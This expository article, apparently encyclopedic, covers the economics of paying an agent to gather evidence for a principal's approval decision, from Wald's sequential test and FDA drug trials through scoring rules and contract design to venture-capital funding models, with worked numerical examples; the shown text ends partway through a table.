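# Paying for samples: dynamic mechanism design when an agent gathers the evidence for a principal's decision

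## The decision problem, and what changes when someone else takes the samples

Dynamic mechanism design with costly sampling is a branch of economic theory, closely related to statistics, that studies decisions based on evidence someone else collects. A principal must approve or reject something, and an agent gathers the evidence for her one sample at a time. Each sample costs money, and the agent gains if the principal approves. Researchers try to find which payments and approval rules make the agent sample and stop as the principal would want, and how much she must give up to achieve this.

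Drug approval is the standard application. In the United States, as McClellan (2022) describes in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug based on clinical trials that the drug company runs itself. The company pays for the trial, wants approval sooner than the FDA does, and may know things about the drug from its own laboratory work before the trial begins. The FDA is therefore the principal, which some authors call the "evaluator" or "regulator", and the company is the agent, also called the "informer", "sponsor" or "experimenter". Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, recount that Congress first required companies to submit safety data before marketing a drug in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent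 hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, find the same structure in venture funding and in technology companies' internal experimentation platforms.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out what one person would do if they took the samples, paid for them and made the decision. His solution is still the benchmark for seeing what goes wrong when two parties divide these roles.

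### One person who samples, pays and decides

Statisticians before Wald mostly fixed the number of samples in advance. During the war, a US Navy captain objected that long firing trials were wasteful because a seasoned officer would often see the answer well before the end. His complaint reached Wald through Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis. Lai (2001), in *Sequential Analysis*, dates Wald's answer, the sequential probability ratio test, to 1943, and credits Barnard in Britain with reaching the same idea independently. Wald (1945) published the test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) puts the idea most plainly. The statistician decides in advance which risks of a wrong choice are acceptable, then accumulates cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick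 (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, then assigned losses to wrong actions and costs to sampling, and explicitly solved the case of two actions and a constant cost per sample.

Suppose a product is either good or bad. The belief is the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is good. Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{bad})}$$

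The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the product is good than if it is bad. Each independent sample multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio.

At any belief $p$ the decision-maker has three options. She can reject, which is worth nothing. She can approve, which gains $g$ if the product is good and loses $b$ if it is bad. Or she can pay $c$ for another sample and face the same choice again at the new belief $p'$. If $V(p)$ stands for what her position is worth when she chooses well from here on, then

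$$V(p)=\max\{\,0,\;\; pg-(1-p)b,\;\; -c+\mathbb{E}[V(p')]\,\}.$$

This is the Wald–Bellman equation. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* shows, its solution always has two thresholds, an upper one for approval and a lower one for rejection, and she keeps sampling only while her belief lies between them. Another sample can change the decision when her belief is in the middle, but near 0 or 1 it hardly can, so it isn't worth its price.

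The usual proof that such an equation has exactly one solution relies on discounting the future, but Wald's problem has no discounting. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) prove that the equation has exactly one solution, assuming only that good and bad products generate different distributions of results. They also prove that value iteration, which starts from a suitable guess for $V$ and repeatedly puts it through the right-hand side, converges to that solution.

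Neither threshold depends on how the decision-maker reached her current belief. The belief already contains everything the past results imply about future ones, and she can't recover what she has already spent on samples. With no deadline and a constant price per sample, she faces the same decision at a given belief on day five as on day fifty. McClellan points out that, as a result, the probability that an approved product is bad is the same however long the testing took.

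This is a fairly special property. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, study a decision-maker who doesn't know how much her options differ, if at all. Evenly balanced evidence after a long time suggests to her that the difference is small, so the range in which she keeps sampling shrinks towards zero. A fixed final date also shrinks this range. In Bai's *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), two rivals race to act first, and those who gather information stop at random times instead of at a fixed belief.

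### A worked example

Let the prior probability that the product is good be 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. Each test is correct with probability 2/3, so a success has likelihood ratio (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and doubles the odds, while a failure halves them. Approving a good product is worth +1, approving a bad one is worth −1, and rejecting either is worth 0. Each test costs 0.01.

Only the net score, successes minus failures, matters. At a net score of $k$, the odds that the product is good are $2^{k-1}$ to 1. The best rule is to approve at five net successes, where the odds are 16 to 1 and the belief is 16/17, and to reject at three net failures, where the odds are 1 to 16 and the belief is 1/17. The two beliefs are equally far from 1/2 because approving a bad product loses 1 and rejecting a good one forgoes 1.

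To value the rule, let $a$ be the probability that testing ends in approval. Nobody can predict which way her own belief will move, so the average of the final beliefs has to equal the prior:

$$\tfrac13 = a\cdot\tfrac{16}{17}+(1-a)\cdot\tfrac1{17},\qquad\text{so}\quad a=\tfrac{14}{45}\approx 0.311.$$

An approval at belief 16/17 is worth 16/17 − 1/17 = 15/17. The rule therefore earns 14/45 × 15/17 = 14/51, about 0.275, before test costs. Perfect knowledge of the product would be worth 1/3.

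The expected number of tests depends on whether the product is good or bad. A good product wins approval with probability $a\cdot\frac{16}{17}\big/\frac13 = \frac{224}{255}$, about 0.878, and a bad one with probability $a\cdot\frac{1}{17}\big/\frac23=\frac{7}{255}$, about 0.027. A good product's score therefore ends, on average, at 5 × 0.878 − 3 × 0.122 ≈ 4.03. It rises by an average of 1/3 per test, so this takes about 12.1 tests. A bad product's score ends at −2.78 on average and falls by an average of 1/3 per test, so it takes about 8.3 tests. Weighting these by the probabilities of a good and a bad product, 1/3 and 2/3, gives an average of 9.6 tests. Testing therefore costs 0.096 on average, which leaves an expected payoff of 0.179.

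The values at each threshold and one step before it confirm the rule. At four net successes, approval is worth 0.778 and continuing is worth 0.794, so she continues. At five, approval is worth 0.882 and one more test is worth 0.878, so she approves. Continuing is still worth 0.016 at two net failures but −0.004 at three, so she rejects at three. The table compares this rule with rules that have nearby thresholds and with the best plan that fixes the number of tests beforehand. False approvals are the percentage of bad products that are approved, and false rejections are the percentage of good products that are rejected.

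| Rule | Average tests | False approvals | False rejections | Value before test costs | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at +4, reject at −2 | 6.0 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.222 | 0.162 |
| Approve at +5, reject at −3 | 9.6 | 2.7% | 12.2% | 0.275 | 0.179 |
| Approve at +6, reject at −4 | 13.1 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.303 | 0.172 |
| Always ten tests, approve at +2 or better | 10 | 7.7% | 21.3% | 0.211 | 0.111 |

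The fixed plan costs about as much as the best sequential one and makes far more mistakes of both kinds. It keeps testing some products after the right decision is clear and has too few tests for the doubtful ones. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves more generally that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the product is good or bad. For error rates of 3% or less, it saves close to half the observations a fixed sample would need, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

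Wald's own version of the test uses no prior and no prices. The tester picks the two error rates and samples until the likelihood ratio leaves a band. Armitage's encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* gives approximate edges for that band. The upper edge is one minus the false-rejection rate, divided by the false-approval rate. The lower edge is the false-rejection rate divided by one minus the false-approval rate. With the example's error rates these come to 32 and 1/8, which are exactly the likelihood ratios at five net successes and three net failures, so both versions give the same rule. In general the formulas are only approximate because the evidence tends to jump past the edge, but here it moves in steps that land on it. Armitage also names two practical weaknesses: a single run can last much longer than the average, and the method is no use where results arrive late, as with a policy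 whose effect shows only after five years.

The search for thresholds can be limited to beliefs between 0.01 and 0.99. At a belief of 0.01 or less, even a test that settled the matter would gain at most 0.01 on average, and it costs 0.01, so she should stop. The same holds at 0.99 and above. Peng and colleagues base their proof on this region of certain stopping and a bound on how long the belief can take to reach it. In the example, the bound is about 450 million tests, while the true average from a prior of 1/3 is about 20. The proof only needs the bound to be finite.

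### Splitting the roles

Henry and Ottaviani split Wald's statistician into two players, one who does the research and one who decides. If we split the example the same way, the principal keeps the +1 and −1 payoffs and pays for no tests. The agent pays 0.01 per test and receives a benefit, say 0.3, whenever the principal approves, whether or not approval is right. He now cares about the truth only as a means to approval, and four things can go wrong.

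The agent may stop as soon as he can get approval. The myopic threshold is the belief at which the principal would be indifferent between approving and rejecting if she had to decide at once. Here it is 1/2, and a single success on the first test reaches it. If she approves at that belief, the agent stops testing, so half the products that pass are bad and the approvals are worth nothing to her on average. Wald's decision-maker would continue testing at the same belief and value her position at 0.335. Further testing adds more value at this belief than at any other, so this is about the worst place to stop.

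Suppose she insists on five net successes. The agent may quit early, because he pays for the samples and she gets most of the benefit of a correct decision. His quitting threshold, the level of evidence at which he gives up, moves from three net failures to one. Good products fail to win approval 49% of the time instead of 12%. The principal's gain drops from 0.275 to 0.159. Even though her tests are free, she gains less than the 0.179 that the single decision-maker keeps after paying for tests. If approval were worth less than about 0.21 to the agent, he wouldn't run the first test. Chugg and colleagues note the same imbalance in real trials, where letting a study continue once the FDA has authorised it may cost the agency very little, while the company still has to treat and monitor patients.

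So far the principal has seen every sample and its result. If she cannot see whether the agent took a sample, the problem is called moral hazard, and he can save his 0.01 and make the result up. If she cannot see what the sample showed, the problem is called hidden information, and he can run real tests and report only the successes. A bad product succeeds in one test out of three, so five successes take fifteen tests on average and cost 0.15, half of what approval brings him. Every agent can then show five successes, so her belief should stay at 1/3.

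The last problem is the agent's private type, meaning something he knows before the contract is signed, such as his own prior belief or his ability. An agent's laboratory work might leave him with odds of 1 to 4, for example, when the principal assumes 1 to 2. At an approval benefit of 0.3, he still finds it just worth starting. If he reaches five net successes, the true odds are 8 to 1, so one such approval in nine is bad, while the principal thinks she is accepting one in seventeen. An agent with odds of 1 to 8 stays out, so the standard already screens out some agents. Statisticians have recently built models around that entry decision. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the principal posts a menu of approval thresholds, rewards and entry costs, and the agent uses his private knowledge to decide whether to enter and which item to take. In *Strategic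 Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a firm knows how effective its drug is and chooses how many samples to collect, and the regulator sets the statistical standard that best balances false approvals against false rejections.

### What a contract can depend on

Two further conditions limit what the principal can do about this. One is commitment, the ability to announce a rule in advance and be held to it. Suppose she announces a standard of five net successes, but the agent stops at three and asks for a decision. The belief is then 4/5, so approval is worth 0.6 to her and rejection is worth nothing. Unless something binds her to the standard, she will approve, and the agent knows this. McClellan considers commitment a reasonable assumption for the FDA, which reviews so many drugs that breaking its word on one would damage its dealings over later ones.

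The other is limited liability, which means the principal can withhold payment from the agent but cannot make the agent pay. A large enough fine for every bad product that reached the market would remove most of the agent's bias, but a small company may be unable to pay it. Sometimes the principal cannot pay either. The FDA has no money to offer a company, and in McClellan's model approval is the only reward.

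Within those limits, a contract can use only what both sides can verify:

- The number of samples. An auditor can count enrolled patients without understanding their charts, and that is enough for a refund per test or a minimum trial size.
- The results. If these are public, approval can depend on the whole course of the evidence. For drug trials the case for assuming so is that the regulator can require companies to register experiments in advance and can verify the outcomes.
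- The agent's reports. When only he sees the results, the principal has his word for them, and honesty has to pay better than lying.
- The true state, if it comes to light later. Years of use may reveal whether a drug works, and payment can then reward having been right. A rejected drug may never reveal anything.
- The date on which sampling stops. In the contract of Chugg and colleagues the principal announces her own stopping rule at the start, the agent may stop earlier, and the reward comes either at the end or in instalments that she cannot take back.

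The right payment depends on this list, as even a simple refund of 0.01 for every test shows. If the principal can count the tests, read each result as it arrives and commit to her announcement, the refund reproduces Wald's rule. She pays until the score reaches five, when she approves, or minus three, when she stops paying and the agent won't continue at his own expense. She spends 0.096 on average and keeps the full 0.179. If she can count the tests but sees the results only when he applies for approval, he has no reason ever to quit. Every good product eventually reaches five net successes, as does one bad product in 32, and he goes on testing the other 31 forever at her expense. If she can neither count the tests nor read the results, he bills her for tests he never ran and reports five successes.

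## The first answers: sharing the decision's value and paying for forecasts

If the principal refunds every test but cannot follow the results, the agent has no reason to stop testing. He has to care whether the decision is right, and she can arrange this by giving him a share of what the decision is worth to her. With two adjustments, he then stops exactly where Wald's single decision-maker would. This requires that she can count the tests, and that either the data are public or the product's true quality is later revealed.

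### A share, a refund and a charge

Let $v$ be the decision's realized value to the principal, which is +1, −1 or 0 in the running example. Let $N$ be the number of tests, $c$ the price of each, and $B$ the agent's benefit from approval. Let $A$ be 1 if the principal approves and 0 if she rejects. Without a contract, the agent's payoff is $BA-cN$.

The principal adds three payments. She gives him a share $s$ of $v$, refunds the fraction $1-s$ of every test's price, and charges him $B$ when she approves. His payoff becomes

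$$(BA-cN)+sv+(1-s)cN-BA \;=\; s\,(v-cN).$$

The bracket on the right is what Wald's decision-maker maximises, and multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the best plan. In the running example, the agent therefore asks for approval at five net successes and quits at three net failures. With $s=0.2$ and $B=0.5$, he expects 0.2 × 0.179, or 0.036. The principal expects to keep the other 0.143 and to collect 0.5 in the 31% of cases that end in approval, for a total of 0.298.

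The principal can do all this without knowing the prior or the accuracy of the tests. An agent who privately starts from odds of 1 to 4 will stop at six net successes or two net failures, which bring him to the same odds of 16 to 1 or 1 to 16. His private knowledge therefore improves the decision instead of distorting it.

Apart from the test refunds, the agent's account looks like this:

| Outcome | Share of the value | Charge for approval | Paid to the agent | With his 0.5 from approval |
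|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product approved | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Bad product approved | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Product rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the data are public, the principal can base the agent's share on the belief at the moment of approval, without waiting to learn the truth. At five net successes, the agent's share is 0.2 × 15/17, or 0.176, and he pays her 0.324 immediately.

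The principal now earns 0.5 from every approval, so if she made the decision herself, she would want to approve at any belief above 0.19. To prevent this, she has to commit to approving if and only if the agent asks, or let the charge go to someone else, such as the treasury.

### What breaks the arrangement

Without the share and the charge, an agent whose tests are fully refunded keeps testing as long as approval remains possible, even if the number of tests is capped. With a cap of 100 and approval at five net successes, he gives up only at the 48th failure, when too few tests remain to reach the standard. A bad product takes about 72 tests to fail that many times. The average bill is roughly 0.52, although perfect knowledge of the product would be worth only 0.33. Refunding the tests only after an approval would make him pay for hopeless testing.

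Limited liability rules out the full arrangement, because the agent would owe 0.7 after a bad approval. Even if the principal could seize the 0.5 he gained from the approval, he would be 0.2 short. She could instead pay him 0.5 for every rejection, which would also make him indifferent between the two verdicts without charging him for approval. But 69% of cases end in rejection, so this would cost her 0.344 on average, more than the 0.275 that the decision is worth before test costs. It would also give anybody with a worthless product a reason to submit it.

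The principal also has to know $B$ and $c$, and her mistakes matter more when the agent's share is small. If approval is worth 0.6 to the agent and she charges 0.5, the extra 0.1 is half his share of the value of a correct approval. He then behaves like a decision-maker who gets a bonus of 0.5 for any approval, so he applies at four net successes and quits at four net failures. With a full share, $s=1$, the same error changes neither threshold.

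Errors about the test price have the same effect. At $s=0.2$ she refunds 80% of what she thinks a test costs. If she thinks it costs 0.012 when the true price is 0.01, he pays 0.0004 per test, a fifth of what he should pay. If she thinks it costs 0.0125, his tests are free, and above that he makes money on each one. Invoices would solve this only if he couldn't inflate them.

### Selling the whole project

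The charge for approval removes the agent's bias, but the approval benefit $B$ is still money that somebody receives. A principal who can collect an entry fee before testing begins may do better by letting the agent keep $B$. She promises to pay him $v$, so he pays her if the decision does harm, and she refunds nothing.

The agent now maximises $v+BA-cN$. With $B=0.5$, a good approval is worth 1.5 to him and a bad one costs him 0.5, so he applies at four net successes, where the belief is 8/9, and quits at four net failures. The project is worth 0.345 to him, and the principal can charge him all of it. Under the sharing arrangement she would get 0.334, even if she also took the agent's 0.036 as an entry fee.

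The extra 0.011 comes from approving more often. False approvals rise from 2.7% of bad products to 5.9%, and the decision, net of test costs, is worth 0.010 less to her, but the expected approval benefit rises by 0.021, which she collects through the fee. A venture fund would accept this trade, but a health regulator has no obvious reason to accept worse decisions in exchange for revenue, and the FDA cannot charge such a fee.

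One advantage of selling over sharing is that the principal needs $B$ and $c$ only to set the price. If she gets them wrong, she loses revenue or the buyer, but a buyer who accepts still samples well. Limited liability is a bigger obstacle to selling than to sharing, since a buyer who has paid 0.345 may then owe another 1. *Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution* (2025) studies a related contract and gives conditions under which a principal does best to hire one agent both to investigate a project and to carry it out.

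### Paying for a forecast

When only the agent sees the results but the truth comes out later, the principal can pay him according to his report and what then happens. Such a payment is a scoring rule. Write $S(q,\cdot)$ for the payment after he reports belief $q$. The rule is proper if an agent whose true belief is $p$ can never gain by reporting something else:

$$p\,S(q,\text{good})+(1-p)\,S(q,\text{bad})\;\le\;p\,S(p,\text{good})+(1-p)\,S(p,\text{bad}).$$

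The principal can build a proper rule from any convex curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1. When the agent reports $q$, the principal draws the tangent to the curve at $q$ and pays him the tangent's height at 1 if the product is good and its height at 0 if the product is bad. His expected payment is then the tangent's height at his true belief $p$. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so he does best with the tangent that touches it at $p$, which he gets by reporting $p$.

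The curve $1-p(1-p)$ gives the quadratic rule, which pays an agent who reports $q$ an amount $1-(1-q)^2$ if the product is good and $1-q^2$ if it is bad. An agent who believes the product is good with probability 0.8 expects 0.84 if he reports 0.8, 0.80 if he reports 1 and 0.75 if he reports 0.5.

*Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014) uses the principal's own value of information as the curve. In the running example this is $\max\{0,\,2p-1\}$, which has two straight pieces, one corresponding to a payment of 0 and the other to a payment of +1 or −1. A share of the decision's value is therefore a scoring rule in which the only reports that matter are "approve" and "reject".

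It is easier to make the agent report honestly than to make him test. Suppose the principal pays 0.3 times the quadratic rule. One more test adds at most 0.0083 to the agent's expected payment, when his belief is one half, but it costs him 0.01, so he never tests. He truthfully reports the prior of 1/3, which the principal already knew, and receives an expected payment of 0.233.

Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studies how to pay an agent to be both honest and precise. The agent forecasts the mean of an uncertain outcome and can sharpen the forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision. The principal can verify neither the cost nor the precision, and she wants to minimise her planning losses plus what she pays the agent.

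Suppose the agent pays a penalty of $k$ times the squared forecast error, and precision $h$ costs him $ch$. The part of the expected squared error he can influence is $1/h$, so he minimises $k/h+ch$ and chooses $h=\sqrt{k/c}$. If $k$ equals the principal's own loss per unit of squared error, he chooses the precision she would choose if she faced his costs, whatever the value of $c$.

But she doesn't know those prices, and she has to offer a fixed fee that makes the job worth taking. With $k=1$, an agent with $c=0.01$ bears a total burden of 0.2 and one with $c=0.04$ bears 0.4. The smallest fee that attracts both leaves the first agent with a rent of 0.2. Cutting $k$ to 0.25 halves that rent but also halves the precision either agent buys.

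Osband compares two remedies. The principal can offer a menu of contracts so that agents of different ability choose different ones, or she can make the agents compete. He finds that the menu tends to be worth much less than competition.

Braverman and Oshri show that when the agents have no limited liability, an auction can leave the principal as well off as if she had the second-best agent in-house, without her having to learn anyone's costs. She announces the scoring rule made from her own value function and auctions a contract that pays by it. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two agents with no stake in approval can run the example's tests, one at 0.01 each and the other at 0.02. The contract is worth 0.179 to the first and 0.102 to the second, and each does best to bid that amount. The first wins, pays 0.102, samples by Wald's rule and keeps 0.076. The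 auction cannot combine information from several agents, so the principal gives up whatever the losing bidder could have found out.

### When the agent can leave after learning

Unlike the auction's winner, the agent in *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) may resign. The true state eventually becomes known and the contract can depend on it, but the principal observes neither how the agent investigates nor what he finds.

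They treat the investigation as a single choice, followed by one report. The agent chooses which final beliefs his research might lead to and with what probabilities, subject only to their averaging to the prior. Wald's plan in the running example is one such choice: 16/17 with probability 14/45 and 1/17 with probability 31/45. They also assume that the cost is the average of some convex function of the final belief. The example satisfies this exactly. The expected number of tests is the average of

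$$3\,(2p-1)\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

over the final beliefs, minus its value at the prior. At both thresholds it equals 10.59 and at the prior it equals 1, which gives the 9.6 tests found earlier.

Now suppose the principal sells this project to an agent who has no approval benefit, for a fee of 0.179 due with the final report. After three net failures he would owe the fee and get nothing in return, so he walks away from the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that selling the project fails in this way in almost every case. They also show that a different contract gets the principal any investigation she wants at no more than its cost, provided the agent is risk neutral and she can impose penalties.

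Their solution makes the fee depend on the state. In the example, she can charge the agent 0.779 if the product proves good and pay him 0.121 if it proves bad, whatever he recommends. On average this collects the same 0.179. He cannot influence the state, so his sampling doesn't change. But once the evidence turns against the product, he begins to expect to receive the 0.121, and at three net failures staying to report is worth 0.068 to him. At every score along the way, he does at least as well by continuing as by leaving. To set such a fee, the principal must know the agent's costs precisely. She must also be able to learn the quality of products she rejects, which is often impossible with rejected drugs.

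Whitmeyer and Zhang also allow the agent to have his own stake in the final belief. If both sides know the size of the stake, the principal can treat it as a reduction in the agent's costs, and the paper's results still hold. An approval benefit of known size is one such stake.

Limited liability hurts the principal far more. If the agent has no better use for his time, the cheapest contract sets the lowest payment in each state to zero and keeps the differences between payments that make him investigate. In the example, she can pay him 1 for a correct recommendation and nothing for a wrong one. He then follows Wald's rule and is right 94% of the time, so she pays 0.94 on average for research that costs 0.096. Because the score moves in whole steps, she could cut the bonus to about 0.69 without changing either threshold, but she would still pay 0.65 on average. That is more than the 0.275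 the decision is worth, so she would have to settle for much less research.

If the principal counts the tests, she can pay a bonus of only 0.05 for a correct recommendation and refund 95% of the price of each test. The agent's bonus and his share of the testing costs are both a twentieth of what they were, so his trade-offs don't change. The bonus costs her 0.047 and the refunds cost her 0.091, which leaves her with 0.136. A smaller bonus would cut his rent further, but she would need to know the test price more exactly. With a bonus of 0.05, his tests become free to him if she overestimates the price by 5.3%.

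If the state never becomes known and the principal has no other source of information, Whitmeyer and Zhang consider the case hopeless. Often she does have another source, and people base pay on it. Baseball scouts earn a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and recruiters earn a fee if the firm hires their candidate. Such contracts may be unable to induce every kind of investigation, and they tempt the principal to change her decision to avoid paying the bonus. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) studies a middle case, in which she can base bonuses on a noisy signal of the state.

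### When the principal doesn't know the agent's methods or costs

All the calculations above assume that the principal knows what research the agent can do. In Carroll's *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (2019), she knows only some of the experiments open to him, and judges each contract by the worst that could happen. The state becomes known later, the agent's effort and findings stay hidden, and his pay can never be negative.

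Giving the agent a fixed share of the output guarantees the principal a minimum expected payoff, as Carroll explains in *Robust Incentives for Effort* with an example about ordinary output. Suppose the principal knows of one action that costs the agent 10 and produces 90 on average, and she offers him a third of the output. He would earn 20 from that action after his cost, so he will choose an action she doesn't know about only if he expects to earn at least 20 from it. His third of the output must then average at least 20, so her two thirds must average at least 40.

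When the principal pays for research, a share of a bad decision's value can be negative, so she has to add payments that depend on the state to keep the total at zero or above. Under Carroll's best contract, the agent names the best decision overall and the best one from a shorter list. The principal carries out the first but pays him a fraction of what the second would have earned. Because the shorter list has fewer decisions, smaller state-dependent additions are enough to keep the total from falling below zero.

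Yoder (2022), in *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, instead makes the agent's cost the private information. The principal sees the result of the research, and the agent can neither falsify nor conceal it. Registered clinical trials come close to this.

If a Wald-style agent stops at a belief of 16/17, the principal learns his approval threshold from the result, but not the belief at which he would have quit if the evidence had gone the other way. Suppose she wants a low-cost researcher to use one pair of thresholds and a high-cost researcher another. If she pays by result, either of them could combine the upper threshold from one pair with the lower threshold from the other. Yoder proves that, with two states, she can set the payments so that neither wants to, and that paying for results costs her no more than paying for the experiment itself. Her loss comes entirely from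 not knowing the researchers' costs. To limit the rent of the low-cost researchers, she has everyone except those with the lowest cost run a less informative experiment than she would choose if she knew their costs.

This is reassuring for anyone who can see only how a trial ended, but it depends on there being only two states. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (2023) finds that with more states, payment by results does as well as payment by experiment only under an additional condition on how the experiments vary with the researchers' costs.

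### Removing the middle option

Judges get the same salary whether their verdicts are right or wrong. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, asks how a principal can encourage research when she can't tie pay to the outcome. She sees which action the agent takes but not his effort or findings. They agree on which action is best in each state.

His opening example has three states, low, middle and high, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and one action suited to each. The principal and the agent each get 0 if the action fits the state, −4 if it is one step off and −16 if it is two steps off. Without research, the middle action is best and gives each −3 on average. Learning the state would raise that to 0, so the agent will pay up to 3 for the research, although it is worth 6 to the two together.

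If the principal forbids the middle action, an uninformed agent has to gamble on an extreme and expects −7. An informed agent expects −1, because he loses 4 in the middle state, so research is now worth 6 to him. The principal and the agent both lose when the middle state occurs, so the ban benefits them jointly only if the research costs between 3 and 4. Below 3, the agent would have done the research without the ban, and above 4, the ban harms them more than the information helps.

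In Szalay's general model, the case for restricting the agent's choice is also strongest when he cares moderately about the decision. If he cares very little, motivating him would require too much distortion, and if he cares a great deal, he needs no extra incentive. When the agent responds to money, the principal reduces his pay for choosing a middling option instead of forbidding it.

The ban works only if the principal can commit to it. Once the agent has found that the middle state holds, both sides would like to lift the ban, and if he expects that, he may as well skip the research. Carroll's principal avoids this problem because she shortens only the list that determines the agent's pay and still takes the best action herself. She can do this only if the state later becomes known.

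### Learning the best rule by repeated dealing

A principal who repeatedly faces the same kind of problem can find a good scoring rule by trial and error. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models this as a series of rounds. In each round she announces a rule, the agent picks one of $K$ research methods and reports a belief, she acts on it, and the state is revealed. She sees which method he used but not what it cost him or what he observed. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall of the paper's algorithm, compared with using the best rule from the start, grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds.

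Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, study how many rounds the principal needs to find a scoring rule within $\epsilon$ of the best. With $K$ methods, each able to produce $C$ different observations, the earlier bound grew like $K^6C^3/\epsilon^3$, and theirs grows at most like $K^2C/\epsilon^2$. For five methods and ten observations, the factor multiplying the power of $1/\epsilon$ falls from about 15.6 million to 250, ignoring constants and logarithms.

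The principal cannot try a research method directly. She can only announce a rule and hope it leads the agent to choose that method. The algorithm mixes the rule that currently looks most profitable with one known to make the agent choose the method she wants. If he picks a different method, she searches between the two rules for the point where his choice switches, to learn how the methods' costs differ.

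Both papers assume that the principal starts with one safe rule for every method. Chen and colleagues give an example in which no algorithm can find the best rule without this assumption. The principal can realistically observe the method in some cases, such as when the agent runs a survey on her website. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent considers only the current round. An agent who expected to be hired again could choose methods that make his costs look higher than they are, to get her to pay him more.

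## Financing a search for success, 1998 to 2016

An agent who expects another round of funding has to weigh what he does now against what that round will bring him. From the late 1990s, economists modelled this trade-off with venture capital and research funding in mind. In these models, the agent searches for a success that both sides would recognise, such as a working prototype, and the principal pays for the search until he succeeds or she gives up.

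### A belief that only falls

The project is either feasible or infeasible, and at the start nobody knows which. If it is feasible, each funded period produces a success with probability $\lambda$; otherwise, it never succeeds. Economists call this a bandit model, after the slot machine, because funding each period is like paying to play a machine that may never pay out.

A success settles the question and ends the search. A failure has likelihood ratio $1-\lambda$, because a feasible project fails with probability $1-\lambda$ and an infeasible one always fails. If $\beta_t$ is the belief at the start of period $t$, then after $t-1$ failures

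$$\frac{\beta_t}{1-\beta_t}=\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}\,(1-\lambda)^{t-1}.$$

Let a success be worth $R$ and a period cost $c$. Another period pays for itself if $\beta_t\lambda R\ge c$. Wald's decision-maker also had to value her option to continue, but here that option never changes the answer. The belief can only fall until a success arrives, so if this period isn't worth funding, no later one will be. The efficient plan therefore funds every period in which

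$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}\,(1-\lambda)^{t-1}\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\lambda R-c}.$$

Suppose a success is worth 100, funding a project costs 8.5 per period, a feasible project succeeds in half its funded periods, and the prior probability that the project is feasible is 0.8.

| Period | Odds of feasibility | Belief | Chance of success this period | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 40% | +31.5 |
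| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 33% | +24.8 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 25% | +16.5 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | 17% | +8.2 |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 10% | +1.5 |
| 6 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 | 6% | −2.9 |

The search should stop after five failures. It then succeeds 77.5% of the time and is worth 55.8 on average after costs.

### An agent who can pocket the money

In *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997; journal version 1998), the agent is an entrepreneur with no money of his own. The principal is a venture capitalist who gives him funds each period but cannot see whether he invests them or spends them on himself. Venture capitalists compete for the project, so the agent keeps whatever it earns beyond its costs.

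If the principal funds one period at a time, she must expect at least 8.5 back from each. The agent's share must also be worth at least 8.5 to him, or he will pocket the money. The expected prize must therefore be at least 17, which requires a belief of at least 0.34, twice the efficient quitting threshold of 0.17. The expected prize in the fourth period is only 16.7, so funding ends after three periods at the latest.

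A long-term contract lets the principal lose money in a late period and recover it from earlier ones. But a promise of later funding also makes it more tempting to divert today's. Let $G_t$ be what the agent expects from period $t$ onwards if the project is feasible and he invests honestly. An infeasible project pays him nothing, so honesty is worth $\beta_tG_t$. If he diverts this period's money, he keeps $c$ and moves on to the next period with his belief unchanged, since he has tried nothing. That is worth $c+\beta_tG_{t+1}$. The cheapest contract that keeps him honest makes the two equal:

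$$G_t=\frac{c}{\beta_t}+G_{t+1}.$$

Funding through period $T$ therefore has to give the agent at least $\beta_1\left(\frac{c}{\beta_1}+\dots+\frac{c}{\beta_T}\right)$ in expectation. Each added period raises this minimum by more than the one before, because the belief in the denominator is lower.

| Periods funded | Value after costs | Least the agent must expect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 8.5 | 23.0 |
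| 2 | 46.4 | 18.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 53.0 | 32.3 | 20.7 |
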